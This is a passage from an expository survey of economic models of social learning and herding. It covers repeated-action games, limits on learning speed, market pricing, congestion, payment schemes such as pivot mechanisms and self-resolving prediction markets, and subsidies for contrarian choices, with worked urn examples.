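Threats to withhold information can be credible in other settings. Luo and Wolitzky study finite groups in which each player again gets one signal, chooses repeatedly and watches everyone else. With two states, two signals and two actions, they find equilibria in which large groups of patient players do hardly better than if each had only her own signal. If a player acts on her signal too early, the others wait longer before acting on theirs. This threat is credible because these are sequential equilibria, in which every player's behaviour is optimal after any history.

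In the same games, Luo and Wolitzky found equilibria in which every player expects almost as high a payoff as if she knew the state, provided the group is large and patient enough. Such equilibria exist even if nobody would reveal anything by maximizing her current payoff, but they are difficult to arrange. In the urn example, suppose many students guess repeatedly and everyone sees all the guesses. The initial odds are 3 to 1 in favour of yellow, so a single blue draw isn't enough to make a student say blue. If all the students care only about getting their current guess right, they say yellow forever.

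Suppose instead that one student, whom Luo and Wolitzky would call a bellwether, announces her draw in the first round. If she says blue, the odds for yellow fall to 3 to 2. The others then follow their own draws in the second round, and from the third round on practically everyone knows the majority colour. But a patient bellwether would want the others to follow their own draws even if she had drawn yellow. Saying blue would then lower her expected number of correct guesses by 5/7 in the first round and raise it by 1/7 in every round from the third onwards, which is worthwhile if δ exceeds about 0.85. The others would anticipate this and learn nothing from her guess.

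Three bellwethers do better, because self-interest can lead each of them to announce her draw. The other students now follow their own draws only if exactly two bellwethers say blue. When a bellwether has drawn yellow, saying blue produces this outcome if exactly one of the other two says blue, and saying yellow produces it if both do. In this example the two possibilities are worth exactly the same to her in later rounds, so she says yellow, which is more likely to be correct in the current round. If she drew blue, she prefers to say blue as long as δ exceeds about 0.72.

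This small example falls well short of full information, because learning continues only if exactly two of the three say blue. Luo and Wolitzky's general construction must also allow for the possibility that either action may be the one that induces others to reveal their signals. If players could announce their signals in words, sharing them would be easy, but they would be indifferent between lying and telling the truth. In Luo and Wolitzky's good equilibria, players almost always strictly prefer to follow the equilibrium.

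Patience can also make no difference. In *Strategic Observational Learning*, Migrow (2023) considered two players who each receive one signal about a number and repeatedly guess whether it is positive or negative. If the prior and the signals are symmetric around zero, there is an equilibrium in which both players always make the best guess for the current round, however patient they are. Once they agree, their guess is the one they would make if they pooled their signals, so neither could gain by experimenting to learn more.

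Without this symmetry, the players may agree before they have learned everything useful. A player who is almost undecided can then give up a tiny amount of current payoff to learn more from the other. Migrow showed that in an infinite game, myopic play is no longer an equilibrium if players have any patience.

### What agreement implies about learning

These models are hard to solve round by round, so *Social Learning Equilibria* (Mossel, Mueller-Frank and colleagues, 2019) studies only their long-run outcomes. A social learning equilibrium specifies what each agent finally knows and an action that is best for her given that knowledge. In a large class of learning games, including the queue and the network game, the long-run outcome of any Nash equilibrium is a social learning equilibrium.

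Their main theorem is that if infinitely many agents have unbounded signals and almost all of them end up choosing the same action, that action must be right. The proof uses the fact that an event determined by many independent signals can depend noticeably on only a few of them. For example, at most 10,000 signals can be more than 0.01 away from independence of the consensus, by the proof's measure. Almost everyone's signal is therefore nearly independent of the consensus. If the consensus were right only 95 per cent of the time, some agents would have signals strong enough to make them more than 95 per cent sure of the other action, because signals are unbounded. Those agents would abandon the consensus, so it could not last.

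*Social Learning Equilibria* also proves that agents converge on a single action in any strongly connected network, where a chain of observations links everyone to everyone else. With unbounded signals, agents therefore learn the truth even in the royal family and mad king examples.

When signals are bounded, the theorem guarantees only that the consensus is right at least as often as the strongest possible signal. In one example, signals are right 60 per cent of the time, five agents share theirs, and everyone else learns only which action those five favour. Everyone follows the five, who are right about 68 per cent of the time. Agents with weak signals can thus agree without learning the truth, which is why Mossel, Sly and Tamuz needed a condition on the network.

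### A speed limit when signals keep arriving

If every agent receives a fresh signal in each round, she eventually learns the truth even by herself, and others can only help her learn faster. *Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks* (Huang, Strack and Tamuz, 2023) measures speed by the number *r* for which the probability of a mistake in round *t* falls roughly like e^(−*rt*). If *n* agents shared all their signals, they would learn *n* times as fast as one agent. When they see only their neighbours' actions, their speed stays below a fixed limit, however many agents there are. This limit is twice the largest amount by which one signal can change the log-odds. It holds in every equilibrium, for any discount factor δ below one and any strongly connected network.

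Everyone in such a network learns equally fast, because an agent can always copy a neighbour and do almost as well. If agents learned faster than the limit, their neighbours' actions would become so much more reliable than their own accumulated signals that they would ignore those signals. Their actions would then stop revealing new evidence, so learning could not remain that fast.

Brandl (2025), in *The Social Learning Barrier*, found a tighter limit on learning speed that holds whatever rules a planner imposes on the agents, so selfishness is not the cause. At least one agent learns no faster than the average amount by which a signal raises the log-odds of the true state. For signals that are right with probability *p*, that average is (2*p* − 1) ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

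| Chance that a signal is right | Speed alone | Limit found by Brandl | Limit found by Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.059 | 0.231 | 1.386 |
| 3/4 | 0.144 | 0.549 | 2.197 |
| 9/10 | 0.511 | 1.758 | 4.394 |

In all three rows, four people who shared their signals would learn faster than the slowest member of any society whose members see only actions. The reason is that agents must depart from a consensus rarely, but often enough to correct a wrong one. The same conflict arose in every protocol for the queue.

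A planner can get arbitrarily close to Brandl's limit if signals are independent and there are enough agents. When everyone sees everyone, the planner can have each agent follow her own accumulated signals if they favour one state about as strongly as she would expect if that state were true, and otherwise copy the previous round's majority. Selfish agents wouldn't follow this rule, because any one of them could learn faster by always copying the majority. It is still unknown whether any equilibrium lets every agent learn faster than she would alone.

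### If each agent acts only once

The queue in the original question violates both conditions for an egalitarian network, because later agents watch ever more people, without limit, and nobody watches anyone behind her. Limiting how many people each agent sees is not enough, as the earlier chain of students showed. But if people in an infinite chain watch their neighbours on both sides and keep choosing, they all eventually choose correctly, even with weak signals, as long as private beliefs vary continuously.

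Much of the difference arises in the first round, when nobody has anyone to copy. If all agents then follow their own signals, as myopic ones do, their actions provide one independent piece of evidence per person. In a queue, only the people at the front have no one to copy. Agents who act repeatedly can also correct a mistaken first choice, whereas an agent in a queue who reveals a misleading signal by acting on it stays wrong. The impossibility of almost sure learning with bounded signals therefore doesn't carry over, because even if infinitely many people are wrong in the first round, each makes only finitely many mistakes.

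Acting once also removes the bellwether's motive, because she accepts a loss now only in order to use what others reveal later.

Giving agents a limited number of extra choices may not be enough for them to reach the truth. *Social Learning Equilibria* includes a queue in which each agent acts in 101 consecutive periods and sees all earlier actions. All but finitely many agents make the same final choice, and that choice is correct if signals are unbounded. If signals are bounded, the paper's general theorem guarantees no better outcome than agents already reach in the ordinary queue, where each acts once.

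## Markets in which copying the crowd becomes costly

In the settings so far, an option's price does not depend on how many people have already chosen it. In a market, buying raises the price, which can lead even a selfish agent who acts only once to reveal a weak signal. Avery and Zemsky proved in 1998 that no trader gains by following the crowd against her own signal if the price always equals the asset's expected value given past trades and the only uncertainty is whether that value is high or low.

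### Paying for what the crowd knows

Suppose the students in the urn experiment trade a ticket that pays 1 if the majority colour is blue and 0 if it is yellow. Each student may buy or sell one ticket. If the price stays at 1/2, buying amounts to saying blue and selling to saying yellow, so, as before, a cascade starts if the first two students buy.

Now suppose that a market maker, a dealer who trades with everyone, moves the price to the ticket's expected value after each trade. After two purchases the price is 4/5. The third student values the ticket at 8/9 if she draws blue, so she buys, and at 2/3 if she draws yellow, so she sells. Whatever the earlier trades were, a blue draw raises a student's estimate above the price and a yellow draw lowers it below. Every trade therefore reveals a draw, and the price is as accurate as if all the draws were public.

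The price already reflects the history, so only the student's own draw gives her an advantage. In the ordinary queue, a student who drew yellow after two blue guesses would lower her chance of being right by 1/3 by guessing yellow. In the market, she expects to gain 2/15 by selling.

Her gains must come from someone else's losses. In Glosten and Milgrom's standard 1985 model, the losers are noise traders, who trade for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, and the market maker breaks even by charging buyers more than he pays sellers. If half of all traders are noise traders who buy or sell at random, then at public odds of 4 to 1 the market maker sells at about 0.85 and buys at about 0.74. The students still trade on their draws, but each trade now moves the odds by a factor of 7/5 instead of 2.

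The price in this market converges to the ticket's true value, but some traders keep taking the wrong action. If the majority is blue, a third of the students draw yellow and sell, however late they arrive. Asymptotic learning in the sense used so far therefore fails, although a student who sells a ticket worth 1 for 0.999 loses only 0.001.

Trading must also be nearly free, because the value of a draw shrinks as the price nears 0 or 1. Suppose the market maker quotes a single price and each trade costs 0.01. Once one colour leads by seven draws, no student can expect to earn back the fee, whatever she draws. The price then stays at 128/129 or 1/129, and it favours the wrong colour once in 129 times.

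### Two firms competing for each customer

Most goods have no market maker, and the firms that sell them set prices to make a profit. *The Implications of Pricing on Social Learning* (Arieli, Koren and Smorodinsky, 2019) studies two firms with rival products. Depending on the state, one product is worth 1 to every consumer and the other is worth 0. Production costs nothing. Both firms see all past prices and purchases but receive no signals. In each period, the firms set prices simultaneously. One consumer then arrives, receives a private signal and buys from one firm or neither.

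Learning can stop even though the unpopular firm can cut its price to attract consumers whose signals favour it, because the popular firm can cut its price too. Whether the popular firm does so depends on how many consumers have signals close to the strongest possible ones. Arieli and colleagues call these consumers nonconformists, since they are the most likely to buy the unpopular product. Signals have the vanishing likelihood property if the density of private beliefs falls to zero at both ends of their range, which makes nonconformists rare.

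This property does not hold for the bounded signals in earlier examples, where private beliefs are spread evenly between 1/4 and 3/4. It does hold if the density of beliefs over that range rises linearly from zero at each end to a peak at 1/2. It never holds for signals with finitely many values, such as draws from the urn.

The theorem for bounded signals covers firms that maximise current profit. If signals have the vanishing likelihood property, asymptotic learning occurs in every equilibrium, and the probability that consumers buy the better product tends to one. If signals lack the property, learning always fails, meaning that the public belief has a positive probability of stopping short of certainty. Unbounded signals lead to learning in either case.

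An example shows why many nonconformists make things worse. Let the public odds be 99 to 1 in favour of firm 0, and let its rival give its product away. A consumer with the strongest contrary signal still puts the odds that firm 0's product is better at 33 to 1, so firm 0 can keep even her at a price of 0.941. Now suppose it considers charging 0.01 more.

| Private beliefs between 1/4 and 3/4 | Customers lost | Revenue per consumer at 0.941 | Revenue per consumer at 0.951 |
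|---|---|---|---|
| spread evenly | 4.1% | 0.941 | 0.912 |
| rare near the ends | 0.6% | 0.941 | 0.945 |

When beliefs are evenly spread, the firm keeps its price low enough to sell to everyone, and people learn nothing more from purchases. If nonconformists are rare, the firm charges a higher price and lets them buy from the rival. Their purchases can eventually overturn a wrong consensus.

A market without the vanishing likelihood property may still make few mistakes. In the evenly spread example, firm 0 starts selling to everyone only when the public odds pass about 30 to 1. If the two products are equally likely to be better at the start, the market therefore settles on the worse one at most about 1 time in 31. If both prices were fixed and equal, it would do so 1 time in 4.

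The positive result also holds when firms are farsighted, for any discount factor below one. Arieli and colleagues proved only that, without vanishing likelihood, learning fails in some equilibrium, and they conjecture that it fails in all of them. They suggest a minimum price as a remedy, since it would stop the popular firm from undercutting its rival.

Arieli and colleagues illustrate the theory with two product launches. When Amazon began selling books online at 40 per cent off, Barnes & Noble kept its discounts at 20 to 30 per cent, and Amazon eventually became the market leader. A month before Sega launched the Dreamcast, Sony cut the price of its PlayStation by 30 per cent. Many now consider the Dreamcast the better console, but Sega abandoned it within two years. Arieli and colleagues suggest that nonconformists were rare among book buyers and common among gamers. But they advise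 caution about the comparison, and nobody measured the distribution of signals in either market.

### A single seller

Even a monopolist, with no rival to keep out, may stop learning by selling to everyone. In *Monopoly pricing in the binary herding model* (Bose, Orosel and colleagues, 2007), each buyer receives one of two signals, as in the urn. At any public belief, a seller who wants to sell needs to consider only two prices. The pooling price is the most that a buyer with a bad signal would pay, so everyone buys and nobody learns anything. The separating price is the most that a buyer with a good signal would pay, so each buyer's decision reveals her signal.

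Suppose the good is worth 1 or 0 and costs nothing to make, and signals are right two times in three. At public odds of 4 to 1, the separating price of 8/9 attracts 60 per cent of buyers and earns 0.53 on average, while the pooling price of 2/3 earns 0.67. But revealing signals raises expected future profits, so a patient seller accepts lower profits for a while. Starting from even odds, a seller with a discount factor of 0.9 charges separating prices until purchases lead refusals by three. A seller with a discount factor of 0.99 does so until the lead is six. These happen to be the leads at which the planner in the section on altruism would let copying begin.

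If the good is worthless, such a lead may never arise. For the seller with a discount factor of 0.9, it arises with probability 1/8. If it never arises, the price drifts towards zero and buyers learn that the good is worthless.

This outcome requires the production cost to equal the good's low value and the signals to be right more than about 62 per cent of the time. If the cost is below the low value, herding is certain, but it does no harm because everyone ought to buy anyway. If the cost is above the low value, either everyone ends up buying or the seller leaves the market, even though the product may be good. Orosel, Ottaviani and colleagues found in *Dynamic Monopoly Pricing and Herding* that a monopolist generally ends up in one of these two positions.

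That result assumes finitely many signals, which never have the vanishing likelihood property. Arieli and colleagues note that if signals had this property, asymptotic learning would also occur under a monopoly, at least if the good is worth 1 or 0 and costs nothing to make. The difference between the two sets of results therefore comes more from the signals than from the number of sellers.

Prices must also respond to past purchases. Welch (1992) showed that a monopolist who must set one price forever does best with a low price that starts a herd at once. Lukyanov and Azova (2025) found in *Herding Prices* that wrong cascades still occur with positive probability when two sellers post fixed prices.

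### Assets with more than two possible values

When an asset has only two possible values, a good signal always makes a trader more optimistic than the market, but with three values the same signal can make her more optimistic at one price and more pessimistic at another. Park and Sabourian (2011), in *Herding and Contrarian Behavior in Financial Markets*, give the example of a financial institution whose competitor has just failed. The institution may fail too, carry on as before or gain the competitor's customers.

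Suppose its shares are worth 0, 1 or 2 in these three cases, which are equally likely at first. One investor has a signal that has probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4 in the three cases. Park and Sabourian call such a signal U-shaped because it is more likely in both extreme cases than in the middle one. A second investor has a hill-shaped signal, with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4.

| What the public knows | Price | Investor with the U-shaped signal | Investor with the hill-shaped signal |
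|---|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | 1.00 | values it at 0.83 and sells | values it at 1.17 and buys |
| failure is ruled out | 1.50 | values it at 1.67 and buys | values it at 1.40 and sells |
| a gain is ruled out | 0.50 | values it at 0.25 and sells | values it at 0.75 and buys |

When the price rises, the first investor switches from selling to buying, and the second switches from buying to selling. In the full model, past trades replace the public news. Park and Sabourian proved that, with enough noise trading, traders sometimes switch towards the crowd if and only if some signal is U-shaped, and against it if and only if some signal is hill-shaped.

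They call the first kind of switch herding, but people with other signals may still trade the other way, so it isn't a herd in the sense used here. In the example, once failure is ruled out, anyone whose signal is more likely in the middle case than in the best one sells, so trades remain informative. Switching does make prices less stable, however. In a large class of cases, either kind makes prices react more strongly to each trade and widens the gap between buying and selling prices. Trading with the crowd also encourages more of the same, whereas trading against it pushes the price back until the switching stops.

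Other complications can weaken the protection that prices give. Avery and Zemsky had already found herding when traders were unsure whether anything had happened to change an asset's value, though prices hardly moved during the herding in their main example. Romano reports in *Informational Cascades in Financial Economics* that cascades can also form when traders differ in their aversion to risk.

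### What traders do in experiments

*Herd Behavior in a Laboratory Financial Market* (Cipriani and Guarino, 2005) tested the two-value theory by having subjects trade an asset in sequence. In two treatments a fixed rule adjusted the price to past orders, and in another some participants set the price. As the theory predicts, subjects did not herd. But the theory does not explain why some declined to trade and others ignored their own signals to trade against the market.

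Drehmann, Oechssler and Roider, in *Herding and Contrarian Behavior in Financial Markets*, found much the same in an internet experiment with more than 6,400 people, including 267 consultants from an international firm. The moving price prevented herding, but trades against the crowd distorted it, and even after 20 decisions it rarely came close to the asset's true value. This is a serious failure of the theory, which predicts an accurate price as well as an absence of herds. They could explain some of the contrarian trades with models that allow for errors. If some earlier buyers acted by mistake, a price set as if every purchase were evidence is too high.

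Park and Sgroi (2016), in *Herding and Contrarian Behavior in Financial Markets*, tested the three-value theory with about 1,350 trades in six treatments. About 75 per cent of all decisions matched the theory, but only 45 per cent of those by people with U-shaped signals did. Subjects switched towards the crowd in only about 30 per cent of the cases where the theory predicted it, and against the crowd in about 77 per cent. The second figure overstates the support for the theory, since subjects in the earlier experiments traded against the crowd even when they had no reason to. Comparing signals gives better evidence. A hill-shaped signal raised the probability of trading against the crowd by 50 per cent relative to any other signal, while a U-shaped one raised the probability of joining the crowd by only 8 per cent.

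Professionals behaved similarly. *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, by Cipriani and Guarino, reports that they seldom herded when the price adjusted to orders, though some traded against the crowd. When subjects were also unsure whether the asset's value had changed, herding became more common, but less than predicted, and contrarian trading disappeared.

These experiments follow models in which a market maker draws the right conclusion from each order. In *Informational price cascades and non-aggregation of asymmetric information in experimental asset markets*, Shachat and Srinivasan (2011) removed the market maker and let eight subjects trade with one another in an auction. The asset paid one dollar or nothing. Before each of the nine trading periods except the first, one subject privately received a signal of the asset's value, which was right two times in three, as in the urn.

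Prices soon settled at a level that differed from session to session and was uncorrelated with the asset's value. Giving each signal to two subjects made no difference, and prices began to reflect the signals only when four of the eight subjects received each one. Informed subjects often traded soon after receiving their signals, but orders were anonymous and uninformed subjects traded too, so informed subjects could use what they knew without moving the price.

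### Congestion and the wish to be different

Popularity can also reduce an option's value directly. A shopper waits longer in a popular checkout lane, and a firm earns less in a market that others have entered. Heinsalu (2019), in *Herding driven by the desire to differ*, gives agents a payoff of 1 for a correct choice, minus *k* times the share of predecessors who chose the same action. Lukyanov and Ivanik (2025), in *Contrarian Motives in Social Learning*, instead add a bonus for choosing the less popular action, which leads to the same decisions. If a share *f* of earlier students in the urn experiment have said blue, a student says blue only if she thinks its probability is above

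1/2 + *k*(*f* − 1/2).

The table shows what this rule implies for the urn. The lead counts only the draws that earlier guesses have revealed.

| Strength of the motive, *k* | Lead at which copying becomes permanent | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| below 1/3 | 2 | 1 herd in 5 is wrong |
| between 1/3 and 3/5 | 3 | 1 herd in 9 is wrong |
| 0.9 | 6 | 1 herd in 65 is wrong |
| 1 | never | the share of wrong guesses tends to zero |
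| 2 | never | a quarter of guesses remain wrong |

A weak motive to avoid the crowd changes nothing, but a stronger one can end a cascade. As more students copy, blue becomes so crowded that a student who draws yellow prefers to say yellow. At *k* = 1 the cutoff equals *f*, so popularity works like a price, and a student says blue only if she thinks the probability that it is right exceeds its current share of guesses. If *k* is above 1, the public belief still reaches the truth, but some students choose the wrong colour to avoid the crowd. Nothing in the agents' circumstances makes *k* equal to 1, whereas a market maker loses money if he doesn't adjust the price to the public belief.

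Heinsalu reports that earlier work by Gaigl and by Eyster and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. Moderate congestion reduces herding and improves learning, but severe enough congestion makes agents alternate between the two actions, which reveals less about their signals.

Congestion can also increase copying. In Heinsalu's model, signals may be strong or weak. Without congestion, the second agent contradicts the first only if she has a strong contrary signal. With congestion, a weak contrary signal is enough, so her agreement is better evidence for the choice they share. The third agent may then copy them even if she has a strong contrary signal, which she would have followed without congestion.

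A taste for being different can also keep agents buying signals instead of just following the crowd. Lukyanov and Ivanik show that if an agent without a signal would follow the majority, a stronger contrarian motive never lowers the value of a signal to her and can raise it. The motive brings her closer to choosing the other action, so new evidence is more likely to change her decision. But it also makes agents less willing to join a majority that is right.

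## Paying people according to what their successors do

In a market, a trader profits from the information her signal adds to the price. Most settings where people learn in sequence have no such price, but a planner could pay people directly for what others learn from their choices. Smith and colleagues designed such a scheme for selfish agents. Their planner, as in the section on altruism, sees actions but not signals. The derivation below follows Tian.

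### Paying for a contribution that nobody observes

Suppose an agent takes the high action, which is right in the high state. Her contribution is the discounted payoff her successors can expect after seeing that action, minus the best they could have expected without seeing it. This contribution depends on the state, because her action pushes them towards the right choice if the state is high and towards the wrong one if it is low. A pivot mechanism pays people their contributions to everyone else's welfare.

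The planner doesn't know the state, so cannot pay the contribution directly. But the next agent's choice is evidence about the state, because he acts partly on a fresh signal. Let *h* be the probability that he takes the low action if the state is high, and *l* the probability that he takes it if the state is low. The planner pays the first agent *x* if he takes the low action and *y* if he doesn't, and sets the two amounts so that she receives her contribution on average in either state:

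*hx* + (1 − *h*)*y* = her contribution in the high state

*lx* + (1 − *l*)*y* = her contribution in the low state

These equations have exactly one solution whenever *h* and *l* differ. Suppose the successor takes the low action with probability 0.2 in the high state and 0.6 in the low state, and that her contributions are 0.3 and −0.1. Then

0.2*x* + 0.8*y* = 0.3

0.6*x* + 0.4*y* = −0.1.

Subtracting the first from the second gives *y* − *x* = 1, so *y* = 0.5 and *x* = −0.5. The agent pays a fine of 0.5 if her successor takes the low action and receives 0.5 if he does not.

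She doesn't know the state either, but given the state, her signal is independent of his. If she thinks the high state has probability ρ, she expects a payment of 0.3ρ − 0.1(1 − ρ). An altruist with the same belief would value the effect of her action at exactly this amount, so the selfish agent now chooses as the altruist would.

An agent's payment depends only on the public belief, her action and her successor's action. The public belief determines the contributions and the probabilities in the equations. The planner doesn't need to wait for later agents to act, because he already knows their rules and lacks only the state. The successor's action is a noisy observation of the state, which is enough to make the payment correct on average.

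The payments may need to be large. If the successor's probabilities of taking the low action were 0.48 and 0.52, the same contributions would require a payment of 5.1 or a fine of 4.9. The weaker the successor's evidence, the larger the gamble the agent has to take. The scheme works only if she cares about her average payoff and not about the risk.

### Rewards for being imitated

In the numerical example, an agent who takes the high action earns more if her successor takes it too. Subtracting one equation from the other in general gives

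*x* − *y* = (contribution in the low state − contribution in the high state) / (*l* − *h*).

The denominator is positive because the low action is more common in the low state. An agent who takes the high action helps her successors more in the high state, so the numerator is negative. She therefore loses money if her successor takes the low action instead of the high one. For an agent who takes the low action, the numerator is positive, so she also gains money when her successor imitates her rather than taking the other action. Smith and colleagues prove this for two actions when higher beliefs lead to the higher action and the public belief lies outside the cascade set both before and after the agent acts. They compare the scheme to the way academia rewards authors for citations.

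The comparison holds for the direction of the payments but not for their size, as the urn example shows. With a discount factor of 0.9, the planner lets copying begin once one color leads by three guesses, so after two blue guesses the third student should announce her draw. If she says blue, everyone after her says blue too. The fourth student's guess then provides no evidence, and the two equations generally have no solution. Tian solves this by paying nothing for the action that starts the cascade and measuring the other action's contribution against that cascade.

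Compared with a blue cascade, a yellow guess costs her successors about 1.30 discounted correct guesses if the majority is blue and gains them about 6.11 if it is yellow. The fourth student would respond to it by announcing his own draw. If *x* is now her payment when he says yellow and *y* her payment when he says blue, the equations are

(1/3)*x* + (2/3)*y* = −1.30

(2/3)*x* + (1/3)*y* = 6.11,

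so she receives 13.5 if he says yellow and pays 8.7 if he says blue. A student who has drawn yellow expects to make 1.17 from these payments by saying yellow, which easily covers the 1/3 she gives up in accuracy. One who has drawn blue expects to lose 0.47 and says blue.

A flat bonus for being imitated would instead give the third student another reason to follow the crowd. She is certain to be copied if she guesses blue, but if she draws yellow and guesses yellow, the fourth student agrees with her only four times in nine. Under the pivot mechanism, she earns nothing for guessing blue, even though everyone copies her.

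The amounts are also very large compared with the value of a correct guess, which is only 1. The third student's income varies by 22 depending on what the fourth student says, so she would want to bribe him to say yellow, and the model does not account for such deals. To calculate the contributions, the planner must also know the prior and the signal distribution and solve the whole dynamic problem.

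### A balanced budget, and herds that remain

Smith and Sørensen had proposed simpler payments in 1997 that depend only on the public belief and the agent's own action. Adding the same constant to every payment changes nobody's choice, so the planner can choose a constant that balances the budget on average in each period. After two blue guesses, for example, a bonus of 0.30 for guessing yellow and a fee of 0.20 for guessing blue would make the third student guess the color she drew. She draws blue with probability 3/5, so the planner's expected cost is zero.

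Payments of this kind cannot reproduce every plan. They don't vary with the agent's belief, so someone more confident of blue always has a stronger reason to say blue. A very patient planner sometimes wants the reverse, as in the example where agents use an action as a code. Payments that depend on what the successor does can achieve this, because the amount an agent expects to receive varies with her belief about the state.

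Neither scheme leads to asymptotic learning when signals are bounded. Both remove the conflict between the agents and the planner and so implement the planner's discounted optimum, but that optimum still includes wrong herds at any discount factor below one. Once beliefs enter the planner's cascade set, selfish agents already do what the planner wants, so no payments are needed and no new evidence arrives.

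### Paying for improvements to a shared forecast

If students could announce probabilities instead of colours, each announcement would reveal a draw, as in the earlier example with a squared loss. A prediction market can pay for such announcements. Under a market scoring rule, which Hanson introduced in 2003, participants take turns to revise one public forecast, and each is paid for the improvement she makes. If she changes the forecast from *q*ₜ₋₁ to *q*ₜ, the logarithmic version pays

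ln(probability that *q*ₜ gave to the true state) − ln(probability that *q*ₜ₋₁ gave to it).

She cannot control the second term, so she does best to report the probability she believes, which maximizes the expected value of the first.

If the forecast for blue is 4/5 and a student draws yellow, she lowers it to 2/3. She gains ln(5/3), or 0.51, if the majority is yellow and loses ln(6/5), or 0.18, if it is blue. She now thinks blue is twice as likely as yellow, so she expects to gain about 0.05 on average, and she would expect less from any other forecast.

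When the payments are added up, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving only the difference between the last forecast and the first. Starting from even odds, the organiser therefore can never lose more than ln 2, or 0.69, however many students take part. If each student also guesses a colour for the usual prize, she knows every earlier draw when she guesses, and her chance of being right tends to one. Selfish agents with weak signals thus achieve asymptotic learning for a bounded total subsidy.

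They do so in an easier setting than the queue, because they report probabilities and somebody eventually opens the urn. Even a small cost of taking part would eventually stop people from reporting, as trading fees would in the market, because a draw earns only about 0.002 on average once the public odds reach 128 to 1.

### When nobody can open the urn

Some questions never receive a definite answer, such as what would have happened under a policy that nobody adopted. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, replace the true answer with the report of a later participant. Agents arrive one at a time, each sees all earlier reports, and each states a probability. After every report the market closes with probability α. If the last report is *r*, an earlier agent who changed the forecast from *q*ₜ₋₁ to *q*ₜ receives

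*r* ln(*q*ₜ/*q*ₜ₋₁) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*ₜ)/(1 − *q*ₜ₋₁)).

This is the payment from the market scoring rule, averaged as if the final report were the probability of the true answer. The last *k* agents receive a flat fee instead, and no agent knows when she reports whether she will be one of them. If the organiser wants 100 scored reports on average and *k* is 6, then α is 1/106, and an agent has about a 5.5 per cent chance of receiving the flat fee.

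If an agent is truthful and later agents believe her, she expects the final report to equal her own belief on average. Honesty would then be optimal if her report did not affect the final one. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, the forecast starts at 0.5. The first agent's signal moves her belief to either 0.49 or 0.99, and the second agent, whose report will determine the first agent's score, learns almost nothing on her own. If the first agent believes 0.49 and says so, both reports are near 0.49 and her score, before subtracting that of the starting forecast, is −0.693. If she reports 0.99 instead, the second agent believes her, both reports are near 0.99, and her score is −0.055. She gains by misleading the second agent because confident forecasts that agree score better than uncertain ones that agree.

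The same influence arises in the pivot mechanism, because an agent's action also sways the successor whose choice determines her pay. The planner knows how strong the influence is and allows for it in the probabilities *h* and *l*. Srinivasan and colleagues instead rely on the distance between an agent and the final report, since later signals outweigh a single lie if at least *k* of them inform that report. In the urn example, a lie can move the liar's expectation of the final report away from her own belief by at most 0.375 × 0.943^*k*, which falls below 0.02 at *k* = 50.

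Their theorem on truthful reporting requires that:

- agents are rational and indifferent to risk, and all of them know this;
- they share a prior, which is also common knowledge;
- different signals lead to different beliefs;
- signals are independent given the true answer;
- no signal is arbitrarily strong, and no agent's information is arbitrarily weak.

Only the last condition goes beyond the usual assumptions for prediction markets. Bounded signals cause the wrong herds in the queue, but here they help because they limit how far one agent can sway the final report. Under these conditions, truthful reporting is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium if *k* is large enough.

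Their formula for a sufficient *k* gives 6 for the urn, whatever the current forecast, but 6 is too few when the crowd is nearly certain. Suppose the public odds on blue are 64 to 1, a student draws blue, and the sixth student after her makes the final report. By direct calculation, she expects to earn 0.0023 by reporting truthfully and 0.0032 by reporting as if she had drawn yellow, since six draws are unlikely to undo the false impression. At 1,024 to 1, she would need 17 later draws to prefer the truth. The formula assumes that different signals always move an agent's belief by some minimum amount, which is false close to certainty. If markets usually run for much longer than *k* more reports, the forecast must be more extreme before the problem appears, but it still appears for any fixed *k* and α.

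### Other ways to game the forecast

Even if truthful reporting is an equilibrium, there are others. In one, everyone repeats the same forecast regardless of their signals. Schemes that pay for simple agreement would pay the maximum for this. Under this scheme, nobody after the first agent would improve on the previous forecast, so scored agents after her would earn zero, less than they would expect from honest reporting. Everyone could also swap the labels yes and no and earn as much as they would by telling the truth, but Srinivasan and colleagues consider it very unlikely that people would coordinate on this.

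Agents can manipulate the payments most profitably in a variant that scores each report against the one a fixed, even number of places later. If they alternate between reporting 0 and 1, each agent's report is the opposite of the previous one and the same as the one that determines her score, so her payment is infinite. Scoring everyone against the same final report prevents this and limits how much the organiser can lose.

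Some participants may care more about the published forecast than about their pay. According to *self resolving prediction markets*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, if *M* of *N* traders push the forecast in one direction, one of them makes the final report with probability *M*/*N*. The scheme is still better than paying everyone at the closing price of an ordinary market, where honest traders have no reliable reward for opposing a manipulator. Srinivasan and colleagues recommend averaging several final reports, which would also reduce the influence of a single manipulator. According to the critique, the assumption that traders are truthful is shakier if everyone is certain that the true answer will never be used, and the scheme is most promising for questions where later traders will know more than earlier ones but still won't have conclusive evidence.

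There is little evidence on how people behave in such markets. *Self-resolving information markets* reports a laboratory experiment in which people traded very similarly whether or not the market was self-resolving. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is more sceptical. It describes a market on whether scientific studies would replicate. The market predicted 75 per cent of the outcomes correctly, and the organisers settled it at the final prices because the replications were taking too long. But the traders had expected an ordinary market, so their accuracy does not show that self-resolving markets work. The review also argues that an asset with no link to the truth is a bubble, with no fundamental value to guide its price.

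*Collective intelligence in science* (2026) proposes a play-money version for experts who don't know how one another's information is structured. They all start with the same amount. A random draw settles the market, and the final price is the probability that the hypothesis counts as true. The paper argues that it is easy to get participants to share their evidence in a chat and trade as if the truth would settle the market. It bases this partly on an analysis of data from a conventional prediction market, using reasoning that it concedes is not fully formalised.

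## Subsidising choices against the crowd

A planner can also pay for dissent by offering a fixed sum to anyone who takes the contrarian action. The planner can settle this payment without any later choice or report. Brandl and colleagues also let the planner control what each agent learns about the past. They ask whether a planner who sees actions, but not signals or the state, can make learning efficient, meaning that the expected number of wrong choices in the whole queue is finite.

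### What a subsidy does to a decision

A correct choice is worth 1. Suppose an agent has seen her signal and thinks the contrarian action is right with probability *x*, and the planner pays *s* to anyone who takes it. She expects *x* + *s* if she goes against the crowd and 1 − *x* if she follows it, so she goes against it when

*x* > (1 − *s*)/2.

Without a subsidy she needs a probability above 1/2. With a subsidy of 0.9, anything above 5 per cent is enough. In odds, a subsidy has the same effect on her choice as extra evidence for the contrarian action with a likelihood ratio of

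*k* = (1 + *s*)/(1 − *s*).

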